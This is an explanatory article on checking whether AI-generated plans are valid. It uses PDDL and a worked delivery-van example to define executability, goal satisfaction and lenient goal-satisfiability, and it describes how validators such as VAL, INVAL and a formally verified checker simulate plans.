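# Executability and goal satisfaction: the two tests of a valid plan, and where language-model plans fail them

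## What a plan is and the two ways it can fail

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Such a sequence is a valid plan if it passes two tests. The first is executability, which means that each action is possible when its turn comes. The second is goal satisfaction, which means that the goal holds after the last action. Planners, the programs traditionally used for these tasks, build plans that pass both tests. For some years researchers have also asked large language models to write plans as text, and these plans can fail either test. A plan with an action that can't be carried out needs a different repair from one that can be carried out in full but doesn't reach the goal.

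### A delivery

A van with ten litres of fuel is parked at a depot, next to a parcel. The parcel has to end up at a house across town, and the van has to end up back at the depot. The direct road between the depot and the house uses five litres each way. The van can also reach the house by way of a shop, which uses three litres from the depot to the shop and four more from the shop to the house.

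This is a complete planning task because it has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The *state* is everything that is true in the task at a given moment, which here includes where the van is, where the parcel is and how much fuel is left. Most of the state consists of facts that are either true or false, but the fuel is a *numeric variable*, a quantity that actions can test and change. The weather is not part of the state because the task description doesn't include it.

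An *action* has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. Loading the parcel requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place; afterwards the parcel is in the van and no longer at the depot. Driving requires a road from the van's location to its destination and enough fuel; afterwards the van is at the destination and has less fuel. The *goal* is a condition on states that usually leaves much of the state unspecified. Here it covers the parcel and the van but not the fuel, so the van may return with an empty tank.

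A *plan* is an ordered list of actions. For example, in the plan "load the parcel, drive to the house, unload the parcel, drive back", the fuel falls from ten to five to zero, every step is possible, and both parts of the goal hold at the end.

Researchers call this kind of planning *classical*. Each action has exactly one outcome, nothing changes except through the actions, and the description of the initial state is complete. Real deliveries are messier, but these simplifications make it possible to determine whether a plan is valid by calculation alone.

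### Breaking down and missing the goal

Suppose the plan sends the van out through the shop. The van loads the parcel, reaches the shop with seven litres of fuel and the house with three, and unloads. The last drive needs five litres, so the van cannot make it and the plan is not executable. The parcel has been delivered and each of the first four actions could be carried out, but the mistake was the detour to the shop, three steps before the drive that fails.

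Without the return trip, the short plan is to load the van, drive to the house and unload. Every action can be carried out, but the plan ends with the van at the house, which is not where the goal requires it to be.

Researchers use several names for these two failures. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls them "precondition violation" and "goal not reached". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan et al., 2023) divides failed plans into inexecutable ones and ones that run without reaching the goal. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022), which describes a widely used set of planning tests, includes an exercise based on the same division, in which a language model judges a plan it did not write. If the plan can't be executed, the model must name the first impossible action and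 one of that action's unmet preconditions. If the plan runs but doesn't reach the goal, the model must name an unmet goal condition.

A plan that can't be executed fails at a particular step, even if the cause lies earlier, as with the detour. When a plan leaves out the return trip, every step it does contain can be carried out, so the failure can't be traced to any one of them.

Under the usual classification, a plan cannot fail in both ways, because an impossible action leaves no final state in which to check for the goal. Some researchers check anyway by assuming that the impossible action worked, but this is a different and more lenient measure.

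The names "executability" and "goal satisfaction" are clearer than "first test" and "second test" because the order of the tests varies. A program that checks plans has to test executability first, since it reaches the final state only by running the actions. People often put the goal first, presumably because the goal is the point of having a plan. "It fails the first test" can therefore mean either that an action can't be executed or that the plan doesn't achieve the goal.

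### Writing the task down

Planning researchers mostly write their tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Drew McDermott released it in 1998, and planning competitions then made it a standard. Each task has two files. The *domain file* defines what all tasks of one kind share: the types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. The *problem file* lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. All the van's deliveries could use the same domain file, with a new problem file for each day's round.

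The original language had a syntax for numbers, but nobody settled its details or used it in the first two competitions. Fox and Long (2011), in *PDDL2.1*, set out the version that they wrote for the competition of 2002, where numbers became a working part of the language. An action for the van, in their style, looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?a ?b - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?a)
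                     (road ?a ?b)
                     (>= (fuel ?v) (litres ?a ?b)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?a))
               (at ?v ?b)
               (decrease (fuel ?v) (litres ?a ?b))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for objects from the problem file. Operators come before their arguments, so the third precondition means "the van's fuel is at least the number of litres this road costs". Under the effects, `not` removes a fact and `decrease` subtracts. If `?a` is the depot and `?b` is the house, the action requires at least five litres of fuel and then subtracts five.

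The test and the subtraction are separate lines, and the modeller has to keep them consistent. Without the `>=` line, the file would still be correct PDDL, but the van would drive home from the detour with a fuel level of minus two litres.

Fox and Long also show how to model fuel without numbers. The tank has three named levels, full, half and empty, and each drive lowers it by one level, however long the road. This works, but the model can't represent the difference between a five-litre road and a three-litre one, which is the whole difficulty in the van's case. Their version does allow numbers as values, such as the amount of fuel in a van, but not as action parameters, so there is no action "drive at speed *x*" for arbitrary *x*. This keeps the list of possible actions finite.

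McDermott's maxim for PDDL was "physics, not advice". A PDDL task describes what can happen and what should hold at the end, with no hint about which action to try first. Finding the plan is a separate job, and there are now two quite different ways to do it.

### Searching for a plan and writing one

A classical planner searches. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, describes a well-known example, which works forward from the initial state. For the van there are three possible actions at the start: load the parcel, drive to the shop, drive to the house. Each leads to a new state, from which further actions are possible, and so on outwards. The number of states soon becomes enormous in tasks of any size, so the planner uses a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which state to explore next. When it comes to a state in which the goal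 holds, it reads off the actions that led there. (Fast Downward takes tasks without numeric variables, so the van's fuel would have to go back to named levels.)

A plan found in this way passes both tests by construction, because the planner applies only actions whose preconditions hold and stops only at a goal state. The planner may still run out of time or memory and return nothing. Fox and Long note that numeric expressions make planning undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every task whether a plan exists. Even then, a failed search returns no plan rather than an invalid one.

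In end-to-end plan generation a language model writes the whole plan itself, with no planner or checking program to help. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, describe the model in this role as a black-box planner with no explicitly modelled search. What it does is predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the system picks one, adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

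p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to give real texts a high probability. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on texts in ordinary English, each consisting of descriptions of the domain and the task, followed by a plan. They point out that the model learns to predict the words of the descriptions as well as the plan, which people in planning tend to overlook.

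No factor in that product checks the preconditions or the goal. A model that has learned from valid plans should tend to give valid continuations higher probability. It may well track the van's location internally, but the procedure does not require it to. The plan ends when the model produces an end-of-plan marker, whether or not the van is back at the depot.

A prompt can explicitly ask for a valid plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give each model the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist. The last item on the checklist in effect states both tests, requiring that each action be applicable in the state where it occurs and that the plan end in a goal state. The model has no tools to check either condition.

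### Reasoning models

The contrast between searching and writing was clearer a few years ago. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. It still predicts one token at a time, but the working can include a candidate action, the state it would lead to, a note that the van would run out of fuel, and a new attempt from the depot. The resulting text looks very much like search.

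The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, as moving models from passive next-token prediction towards learning to search. One of the survey's examples is Searchformer, a model trained to imitate the classical search algorithm A\* on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

Researchers disagree about whether a general-purpose reasoning model's working-out amounts to search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes two positions. One is that generating text from left to right cannot support the systematic exploration and backtracking that planning needs. The other cites how well reasoning models do on tasks that seem to demand planning. The working-out may also follow a recipe. Corrêa and colleagues often saw a standard trick for block-stacking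 tasks in the reasoning that Gemini models expose: put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. This method takes hardly any search and gives valid but rather long plans.

A reasoning model working alone still counts as end-to-end, because the term depends on the system around the model, not on the text it writes to itself. Reasoning models do complicate comparisons, however. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately excluded them from their study of prompting strategies because these models already do internally part of what the strategies are meant to add.

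### The standard test domains

Three domains are common in this research. In *Blocksworld*, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In *Logistics*, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. In *Gripper*, as *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) describes it, a robot with two arms has to move all the balls from one room to another.

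Gripper, Logistics and Blocksworld are hard in different ways. A Gripper plan can be long, but it repeats the same short routine of taking two balls across, dropping them and going back. Logistics plans are long chains in which each leg depends on the one before. Blocksworld plans can be short but still awkward, because achieving one part of the goal can block another. Suppose the goal is A on B and B on C, and all three blocks start on the table. Putting A on B first is allowed and satisfies half the goal, but A then has to come off again before B can go onto C.

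All three domains have been in print for decades, and the words they use hint at the rules. Anyone who has read about trucks can guess that you load before you drive. *Obfuscated* versions remove these hints by changing the names and keeping the rules. Deceptive versions use misleading words, so in Blocksworld "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Other versions use random strings of letters and digits. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the structure. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, McDermott put such domains into the 1998 competition to ensure that the planners were not secretly tailored to particular domains. With a language model, obfuscated versions test whether it uses the rules in the prompt or relies on text about blocks and trucks from its training data.

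Obfuscation is a good but imperfect test of that, since a model can recognise a domain from its structure alone. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Sokoban in its reasoning even when every name was a random string. There is also a case for obfuscating less. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues scramble the names of objects, so that a memorised plan is less likely to fit, but keep the action names meaningful. They wanted to test planning in natural language, and they argue that full obfuscation would test symbol manipulation instead.

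## Defining executability, goal satisfaction and validity with numeric effects

A delivery problem with a number in its goal illustrates the exact definitions. The van and the parcel are at the depot, and the van has ten litres of fuel. The road from the depot to A uses four litres, the road from A to B uses five, and the direct road from the depot to B uses seven. All three roads are one-way. The `drive` action, defined in PDDL above, requires the van to have at least as much fuel as the road uses. The goal is to have the parcel at B and at least two litres left in the tank, wherever the van ends up.

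### States

A state s is a pair (P, v), where P is the set of facts that are true and v gives the numeric variables their values. In the initial state s₀ these are:

P: at(van, depot), at(parcel, depot), road(depot, A), road(A, B), road(depot, B)

v: fuel = 10, litres(depot, A) = 4, litres(A, B) = 5, litres(depot, B) = 7

The lengths of the roads are numeric variables too, although no action changes them.

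If the problem file leaves out a fact, the fact is not in P and is therefore false, but a number left without a value is undefined, written ⊥, rather than zero. Fox and Long included undefined values in PDDL2.1 because some quantities have no value at the start and get one from an action later. Until then, no comparison that involves the quantity holds, not even a test of whether two undefined quantities are equal. The negation of such a comparison doesn't hold either, because a condition that contains an undefined comparison is itself undefined. If the file didn't give the van's fuel, "the van has at least five litres" and "the van does not have at least five litres" would both fail, and the van could never leave the depot.

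The notation s ⊨ c means that condition c holds in state s. Preconditions and goals are conditions, so the same rules apply to both.

### Actions and their successors

An action a has a precondition pre(a), a set of facts del(a) that it makes false, a set of facts add(a) that it makes true, and possibly some numeric effects. For example, unloading the parcel at B requires that the van is at B and the parcel is in the van. It deletes in(parcel, van) and adds at(parcel, B).

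If a is applicable in s, it leads to a successor state s′ = (P′, v′). The new facts are

P′ = (P \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means "take P, remove the deleted facts, then put in the added ones". The order matters only for a fact that an action both deletes and adds, which ends up true.

PDDL2.1 has five operators for numbers. `assign` sets a variable to a value, `increase` and `decrease` add and subtract, and `scale-up` and `scale-down` multiply and divide. The amount can be an expression that contains other variables. Those variables take their values from s, the state before the action, even if the same action changes them. Fox and Long use McDermott's example of emptying one jug into another, where the action sets the first jug's contents to zero and the second jug's contents to the sum of the two. If the first jug holds three litres and the second holds two, they end up with zero and five.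 A program that applied the two effects one at a time, in that order, would set the first jug to zero, add that zero to the second jug, and lose three litres of water.

One action can also have several effects on the same variable. Suppose that driving used fuel for the distance and some more for the weight of the cargo, in two separate `decrease` lines. Drexler (2025), in *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning*, gives the rule for such cases as a sum:

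v′(x) = v(x) + (all increases of x) − (all decreases of x)

Every amount on the right again takes its value from the old state, so the order of the lines doesn't matter. Multiplications and divisions of the same variable combine in the same way, as a product. Other combinations conflict. Two `assign` effects would give one variable two values, and the result of an `increase` combined with a `scale-up` would depend on which came first. PDDL2.1 rules out actions with such conflicts. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), which describes a numeric planner, avoids the issue by allowing only one numeric effect per variable, since effects that commute can be merged into one.

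This makes "applicable" slightly stricter than "the preconditions hold". In Drexler's version, every amount in the numeric effects must also have a value, the effects must not conflict, and a variable must have a value before an action can add to it, subtract from it or scale it. Only `assign` can give an undefined variable its first value. *The Metric-FF Planning System* likewise treats an action as inapplicable if one of its effects divides by zero, whatever its preconditions. These extra conditions rarely change which actions are applicable in a carefully written domain. For example, the precondition of the van's `drive` action compares the fuel with the length of the road before the effect subtracts one from the other, so the precondition would already fail if either number were undefined.

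### The trace of a plan

Let π = (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) be a plan with n actions. The plan is *executable* if there are states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ such that s₀ is the initial state and, for each i from 0 to n − 1, the action aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ is its successor. These states are the *trace* of the plan, and sₙ is the *final state*. The plan is *valid* if it is executable and the goal G holds in the final state:

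π is valid ⇔ π is executable and sₙ ⊨ G

Huang and colleagues use essentially these definitions, citing a PDDL textbook and *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), a paper on a program that checks plans. The wording derives from Fox and Long, who defined executability separately so that they could define validity as executability plus goal satisfaction. *VAL*'s definition is more general because it also covers quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery that solar panels fill while instruments drain it. Without continuous change, it reduces to the definition above.

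Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, calls an executable plan "sound" and uses "valid" in the usual way. This can be confusing because planning researchers also call a planner sound if every plan it returns is valid.

An executable plan has exactly one trace, because each action has exactly one outcome. For the plan "load the parcel, drive straight to B, unload", the trace is:

| State | Van | Parcel | Fuel |
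|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, at the start | depot | depot | 10 |
| s₁, after loading | depot | in the van | 10 |
| s₂, after driving to B | B | in the van | 3 |
| s₃, after unloading | B | B | 3 |

Each action is applicable in the state before it, and in s₃ the parcel is at B and three litres are left, so this direct plan is valid.

If the van goes through A instead, its fuel falls from ten litres to six and then to one. Both drives are possible, since the second needs five litres and the van has six. The parcel arrives, but the van has one litre left and the goal requires two, so the plan is executable but not valid. No action in this domain adds fuel, so repairing the plan requires removing the detour, whereas the earlier delivery plan that lacked a return trip could be repaired by adding actions at the end.

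A plan can also achieve the goal and then undo it. Suppose we add a fourth action to the direct plan that loads the parcel back into the van at B. This action is applicable because the van and the parcel are both there. The goal holds in s₃, but in s₄ the parcel is in the van and no longer at B. The goal must hold in the final state, so the four-action plan is not valid, although its first three actions alone form a valid plan.

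The plan "drive straight to B, unload" omits loading. The drive is possible, but the unloading isn't, because the parcel is still at the depot. The trace therefore stops after one action, with no final state. Researchers formalize this in different ways, but the plan is not executable under either of the following definitions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treat the step from state to state as a partial function, which has no value for an inapplicable action. *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios for Numeric Planning* (2024) has such an action lead to a special symbol, s⊥, which is not a state.

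### Actions at the same time

So far each plan has been a list of actions, one after another. In PDDL2.1, each action in a plan has a time, and several actions can have the same time. Fox and Long treat a list as a special case, with the first action at time 1 and each later action one unit after the previous one.

When actions happen at the same time, all their preconditions must hold in the state just before. The actions must also follow the "no moving targets" rule, which says that no action may change anything that a simultaneous action tests or uses in a calculation. Two simultaneous actions may change the same number only if each adds to it or subtracts from it.

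Suppose two vans each draw seven litres at the same moment from a tank that contains ten. If the action requires seven litres in the tank, its precondition holds for each van separately, but there isn't enough fuel for both. The rule excludes this pair of actions because each changes the fuel level that the other's precondition depends on. It would exclude them even if the tank contained a thousand litres. Fox and Long accepted this strictness because checking for any overlap is fast, whereas working out which overlaps are harmless could mean trying every order of the actions.

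A plan with simultaneous actions can fail to be executable even if each action is applicable on its own, because two of the actions can interfere. Language models usually write plans as plain lists, in which no two actions share a time, so this interference can't occur.

### Carrying on after an impossible action

The plan without the loading step is partly right, since it takes the van to the correct place by a road that leaves enough fuel, but it gets no credit under the strict definitions. Huang and colleagues therefore also define *goal-satisfiability*, which they describe as an informal notion and not a standard term in planning. A plan is goal-satisfiable if the goal holds at the end when every action's effects are applied, whether or not its preconditions hold.

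The resulting states ŝ₀, ŝ₁, …, ŝₙ form the *lenient trace*. It begins in the initial state, so ŝ₀ = s₀, and each ŝᵢ₊₁ is what the effects of aᵢ make of ŝᵢ. The formulas for the new facts and numbers are the same as before. The only thing missing is the requirement that pre(aᵢ) hold. Then

π is goal-satisfiable ⇔ ŝₙ ⊨ G

In the plan without loading, the drive leaves the van at B with three litres. The unloading then deletes in(parcel, van), which was already false, and adds at(parcel, B). The goal now holds, so the plan is goal-satisfiable. But loading would have deleted at(parcel, depot), so without it the parcel is at both the depot and B.

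An impossible action doesn't always lead to the goal in this way. Suppose the whole plan is to drive from A to B, although the van is at the depot. In the lenient trace, the van ends up at B with five litres but is also still at the depot, because driving from A deletes only at(van, A). The parcel has not moved. This plan is neither executable nor goal-satisfiable.

The five plans compare as follows:

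| Plan | Executable | Goal-satisfiable | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, drive straight to B, unload | yes | yes | yes |
| Load, drive to A, drive to B, unload | yes | no, one litre left | no |
| Load, drive straight to B, unload, load again | yes | no, parcel in the van | no |
| Drive straight to B, unload | no | yes, parcel in two places | no |
| Drive from A to B while at the depot | no | no | no |

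Only the plan that passes both tests is valid, and this is true in general. If a plan is executable, its two traces are identical. They begin in the same state. Whenever they agree up to step i, the next action is applicable, so both traces apply the same effects to the same state and agree at step i + 1 as well. They must therefore end in the same state, and the goal holds at the end of one exactly if it holds at the end of the other. Hence

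π is valid ⇔ π is executable and π is goal-satisfiable

Goal-satisfiability and goal satisfaction are the same for executable plans. They differ only when a plan contains an impossible action. The plan then has no final state in which to test goal satisfaction, but goal-satisfiability is still either true or false.

Another way to carry on is to skip each impossible action instead of applying it. The plan without loading would then leave the parcel at the depot and miss the goal. Since the two conventions give different results even for a plan with two actions, a figure for how many plans "reach the goal regardless of preconditions" means little unless one knows which convention produced it.

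### Where the lenient trace stops making sense

A parcel in two places shows that the lenient trace can enter states that the task does not allow. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, call a state *reachable* if some executable sequence of actions leads to it from the initial state. Modellers write goals and effects with reachable states in mind, so applying them to other states can give strange results.

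The shortest goal-satisfiable plan for this delivery has one action, "unload the parcel at B". The van hasn't moved and the parcel isn't in it, but the action's effect puts the parcel at B, and all ten litres are left. So a goal-satisfiable plan isn't necessarily close to a valid one, because it may contain only the action whose effect matches the goal.

The result of the lenient test can also depend on the wording of the goal. Suppose the goal also required that the parcel not be at the depot. The same plans would be valid, because in every reachable state where the parcel is at B, it isn't at the depot. But "drive straight to B, unload" would no longer be goal-satisfiable, since its lenient trace leaves the parcel in both places. This dependence on wording seems to me a stronger reason for caution than the odd states themselves.

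In other cases the lenient trace has no next state. Suppose the plan continues with a drive from B back to the depot. The roads are one-way, so the problem file gives no length for this drive. In an ordinary trace the action would be inapplicable. The lenient trace has to subtract an undefined number from the fuel, so we can no longer tell whether two litres are left. *The Metric-FF Planning System* gives two reasons why an action may have no result. Its precondition may fail, or one of its numeric effects may have no value. Lenience removes only the first obstacle. Often the precondition is what ensures that the effect has a value. For example, an action that divides a load among the available vans may require at least one van, and if that requirement is ignored, the action can divide by zero.

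Conditional effects, which occur only in some circumstances, cause a subtler problem when preconditions are ignored. Sarrof and colleagues use a version of Gripper in which picking up a heavy ball drains the robot's battery and picking up a light one doesn't. Fox and Long handle such effects by splitting the action into two with the same name, one with the added precondition that the ball is heavy and the other that it isn't. In an ordinary trace, at most one of them is applicable. In the lenient trace, which ignores preconditions, either could apply, so the battery could be full or empty afterwards. Sarrof and colleagues instead keep the condition with the effect, so the lenient trace still has a definite next state. Both treatments give the same result for every executable plan.

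Huang and colleagues' definition doesn't cover these cases. Anyone who computes goal-satisfiability for a domain with numbers or conditional effects has to add a rule, for example that a plan fails the test as soon as an effect has no value.

### The empty plan

A plan with no actions is executable because it contains no action whose precondition could fail. Its trace is the single state s₀, which is both the initial and the final state, so the plan is valid exactly when s₀ satisfies the goal. Fox and Long explicitly allow empty plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues require that the initial state not be a goal state, so in their tasks the empty plan is executable but never valid.

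This matters when researchers count executable plans, since a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues therefore count a plan as executable only if it has more than three actions. Taken literally, the rule also excludes the direct delivery to B, a valid plan with three actions.

An empty answer can also mean that the model's answer is "no plan exists". Kang interprets a plan of length zero this way. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues have models give an explicit "unsolvable" answer, but count it as an empty plan when measuring executability. A model that labels a solvable task "unsolvable" therefore passes the executability test on that task.

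### Goal-satisfiable plans and solvable tasks

A plan is called "goal-satisfiable" because of what happens at the end of one particular lenient trace, not because the goal can be achieved. This differs from the usual sense of "satisfiable", which is that something can be made true. Drexler, for example, calls a numeric condition with placeholders satisfiable in a state if some choice of objects makes it hold. Whether a goal can be achieved depends on the task, and a task is *solvable* if it has at least one valid plan.

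Neither property implies the other. The delivery is solvable because the direct plan is valid, but its detour plan is not goal-satisfiable. If the van starts with six litres instead of ten, the task is unsolvable. The direct road takes seven litres, and driving to A leaves only two for a road that takes five, so no valid plan exists. The one-action plan "unload the parcel at B" is still goal-satisfiable, because it ends with the parcel at B and six litres in the tank.

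For an unsolvable task, every plan is invalid, and the only correct answer is that there is no plan. Many plans for such a task may still be executable. With six litres, the van can load the parcel and drive to A, but it can't get from there to the goal.

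## How a validator checks one plan

A three-action delivery plan takes a minute to check by hand, but entrants in the 2002 planning competition produced more than 5,000 plans, so a program called a validator checked them. In *Validating plans with continuous effects*, Howey and Long (2003) describe the validator as vital to the entrants too, because it showed them what the definitions in PDDL2.1 meant in practice.

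A validator simulates the plan. Comparing the plan's text with a known solution is easier, but it measures similarity rather than validity. In *Plansformer*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on solved planning tasks and scored its plans both ways. In Blocksworld, the plans averaged 0.98 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences they shared with a planner's solutions, but only 90% were valid. Leaving out the last action barely changes the text but can make the plan invalid, and a plan that delivers two parcels in the opposite order may look quite different and still be valid.

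### From text to verdict

A validator for language-model plans needs the model's answer and the two PDDL files. In outline, it works like this:

```
validate(answer, task):
    if the answer contains no plan: return "malformed"
    a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ ← the plan in the answer
    for i from 0 to n − 1:
        if aᵢ does not match the task:
            return "malformed", i
    s ← the initial state
    for i from 0 to n − 1:
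        if aᵢ is not applicable in s:
            return "not executable", i, the conditions that fail
        s ← the successor of s under aᵢ
    if the goal does not hold in s:
        return "goal not reached", the goal conditions that fail
    return "valid"
```

Extraction finds the plan in an answer that may also contain reasoning, headings and revisions. Matching then compares each action with the PDDL files. For `(unload parcel van B)`, the domain file must define an action `unload` with three parameters, and the parcel, the van and B must exist and have the right types. Only the simulation checks whether the parcel is in the van.

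The validator tests the goal after the loop ends. A program that tested the goal after every action and stopped at the first success would wrongly accept the plan that delivers the parcel and then loads it again.

A validator could also match each action just before simulating it, instead of matching the whole plan first. Suppose the second action of a plan is impossible and the fifth mentions a place that doesn't exist. The outline above returns "malformed", but the action-by-action version returns "not executable". The plan is invalid either way, but the choice changes the count of each failure type.

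The simulation is fast. If each action has at most k conditions and effects, and the program can look up a fact in constant time, simulating a plan of n actions takes time proportional to n·k, plus the time to load the initial state and test the goal. Conditions about all objects of a type take longer because the program has to check each one. Even with numeric variables, checking a list of actions always terminates, whereas searching for a plan may not.

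Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also use a whole-plan validator to check actions one at a time. Whenever an agent proposes an action, their program validates everything the agent has done so far with the new action added at the end. For a plan of 63 actions, the longest optimal plan in their tasks, the program simulates 2,016 actions instead of 63, which is wasteful but still takes little compute.

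### VAL

Most of the studies discussed here use VAL, the validator from the 2002 competition. Drew McDermott had already written a simple validator, but it accepted only sequential plans, and PDDL2.1 allows simultaneous actions and actions with durations. Howey and colleagues argue that even a planner with a soundness proof needs checking, since the proof depends on its authors' reading of PDDL. The planner may also have bugs. In 2015 Jendrik Seipp, a developer of Fast Downward, proposed that the planner run VAL by default on every plan it finds.

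Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the command:

```
validate [options] domain.pddl problem.pddl plan1.pddl plan2.pddl
```

Two of the invalid van plans from the previous section show what comes back. The first omits loading:

```
(drive van depot B)
(unload parcel van B)
```

The second loads the parcel but takes the detour through A, so that the van arrives with one litre of fuel when the goal requires two:

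```
(load parcel van depot)
(drive van depot A)
(drive van A B)
(unload parcel van B)
```

Without options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed, so the result is the same for the plan without loading and the detour plan. To find out which test a plan fails, a user needs the verbose output, which lists the actions that failed. For the plan without loading, it lists the unloading at B. No action fails in the detour plan, but the goal is not met. Statick, a program that collects the results of code-checking tools, calls VAL with `-v`, the option for verbose output.

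The name of the failed action may not be enough, because a precondition can have many parts. Howey and colleagues mention a factory machine whose start action has a long precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. They therefore added repair advice, which VAL derives from the failed condition by a few fixed rules:

- If a fact has the wrong truth value, the advice is to make it true or make it false.
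- If a numeric comparison fails, the advice is to satisfy it, and VAL gives the current values of the variables in it.
- If several conditions joined by "and" fail, the advice lists them all, and the plan's author must fix every one.
- If every condition in an "or" fails, the advice lists them, and fixing one is enough.

These lists can be nested, and the same rules apply to preconditions and goals. In the plan without loading, the van is at B, as unloading requires, so the advice is only to make in(parcel, van) true. In the detour plan, the parcel has arrived, so the advice is to satisfy "fuel ≥ 2", with the fuel currently at 1.

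This advice identifies the missing condition but not the action that would achieve it. Howey and colleagues point out that choosing that action is, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself. They automate the easy cases, such as a condition that only one action can achieve. Only loading puts the parcel in the van, but loading has to come before the drive, because by the time the unloading fails, the van is at B and the parcel is still at the depot. The advice for the detour plan is less useful because it doesn't mention the remedy, which is to take the other road.

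VAL can also produce a LaTeX report that describes the simulation step by step and graphs the numeric variables. For the detour plan, the graph would show the fuel falling from ten to six to one. VAL is also useful for plans written by people. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox used it to help human planners correct their plans for space missions.

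### Getting a lenient verdict

A report that a plan failed doesn't show whether the plan is goal-satisfiable, because that depends on its lenient trace. Howey and colleagues define a trace only for executable plans. A program that stops at the first impossible action never reaches the goal test. One that continues looking for failures has to assume something about the state after that action, and its later results depend on that assumption.

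A validator can produce the lenient verdict by changing the simulation loop. When an action is not applicable, the program records the step, applies the effects anyway and continues. After the last action, it reports separately whether any step failed and whether the goal holds. It also needs a rule for effects with no value.

You can also get the lenient trace without changing the validator by deleting all the preconditions from a copy of the domain file, while keeping the conditions on conditional effects. Every action with well-defined effects is then applicable, so the ordinary trace under the copy is the lenient trace under the original. The validator accepts a plan under the copy if the plan is goal-satisfiable, and under the original if the plan is valid. The plan without loading passes under the copy and fails under the original, while the detour plan fails under both.

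### Rounding and tolerance

Most validators for numeric tasks have to deal with rounding. Suppose the van has 0.3 litres of fuel left and must make three short drives that use 0.1 litres each. The fuel is exactly enough, but in the usual double-precision arithmetic, 0.09999999999999998 litres remain after two drives. The third drive requires at least 0.1 litres, so it fails, and the validator classifies a valid plan as not executable.

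The simplest remedy is to measure fuel in tenths of a litre, so that the values are the whole numbers three, two, one and zero. Another is to calculate with exact fractions, although in unusual cases these grow too large to handle. Each time an action squares a variable, the number of digits roughly doubles, so a variable that starts at ten has more than a trillion digits after forty steps. A third option is to accept any comparison that fails by less than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a van with 4.995 litres may take a road that requires five litres and arrive with -0.005 litres. This is usually harmless, but researchers who set tight fuel limits should state which arithmetic they used, since two validators can disagree about a plan that uses exactly the fuel available.

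Validators also have to approximate when quantities change continuously. In an example from *Validating plans with continuous effects*, a generator with room for 60 units of fuel burns one unit per unit of time while a tank drains into it. If refuelling begins five time units after the generator starts, the generator holds 55 units when refuelling begins and 55 when it ends, but more than 61 halfway through. Checking only the two endpoints would miss the overflow, so VAL has to find where the fuel curve crosses the limit. Howey and Long (2003) note in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that VAL finds such points only to within a degree of accuracy.

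PDDL2.1 also has a tolerance for time, the minimum gap between an action that achieves a condition and another that relies on it. In one plan for the generator, the first refuelling ends at time 51 and the second starts at 51.01, because the second requires that no refuelling be in progress. This tolerance doesn't affect the plans language models usually write, which are plain lists whose actions are a full time unit apart.

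### Other validators

VAL is a C++ program with many optimisations, which can make it hard to see whether the code matches the definitions. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found invalid plans that VAL accepted and valid ones that made it crash. Researchers seem to have kept using VAL despite these problems. A few errors would hardly matter in a study of thousands of plans, but they matter more when someone is going to carry out the plan.

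Patrik Haslum wrote *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL Plan Validator, as a second opinion. It is a simple, rather slow Lisp program that closely follows the published definitions. Its documentation recommends using both validators, because agreement should increase confidence in the result, while disagreement points to a bug in one of them or an ambiguity in PDDL. *INVAL* handles numeric variables but not plans with durations. It has bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich found valid plans that it never finished checking.

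They also describe an ambiguity of the kind *INVAL*'s documentation refers to. A grammar for PDDL allows a type to have "either" of two parent types, but the meaning of "either" is unclear, and different validators seem to handle it differently. A plan that depends on such a type may have no correct verdict.

To build their own validator, Abdulaziz and Lammich first defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They then wrote an efficient checking algorithm and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that meet the definition. Isabelle generated the executable validator from this algorithm. The validator is much faster than *INVAL* and about as fast as VAL.

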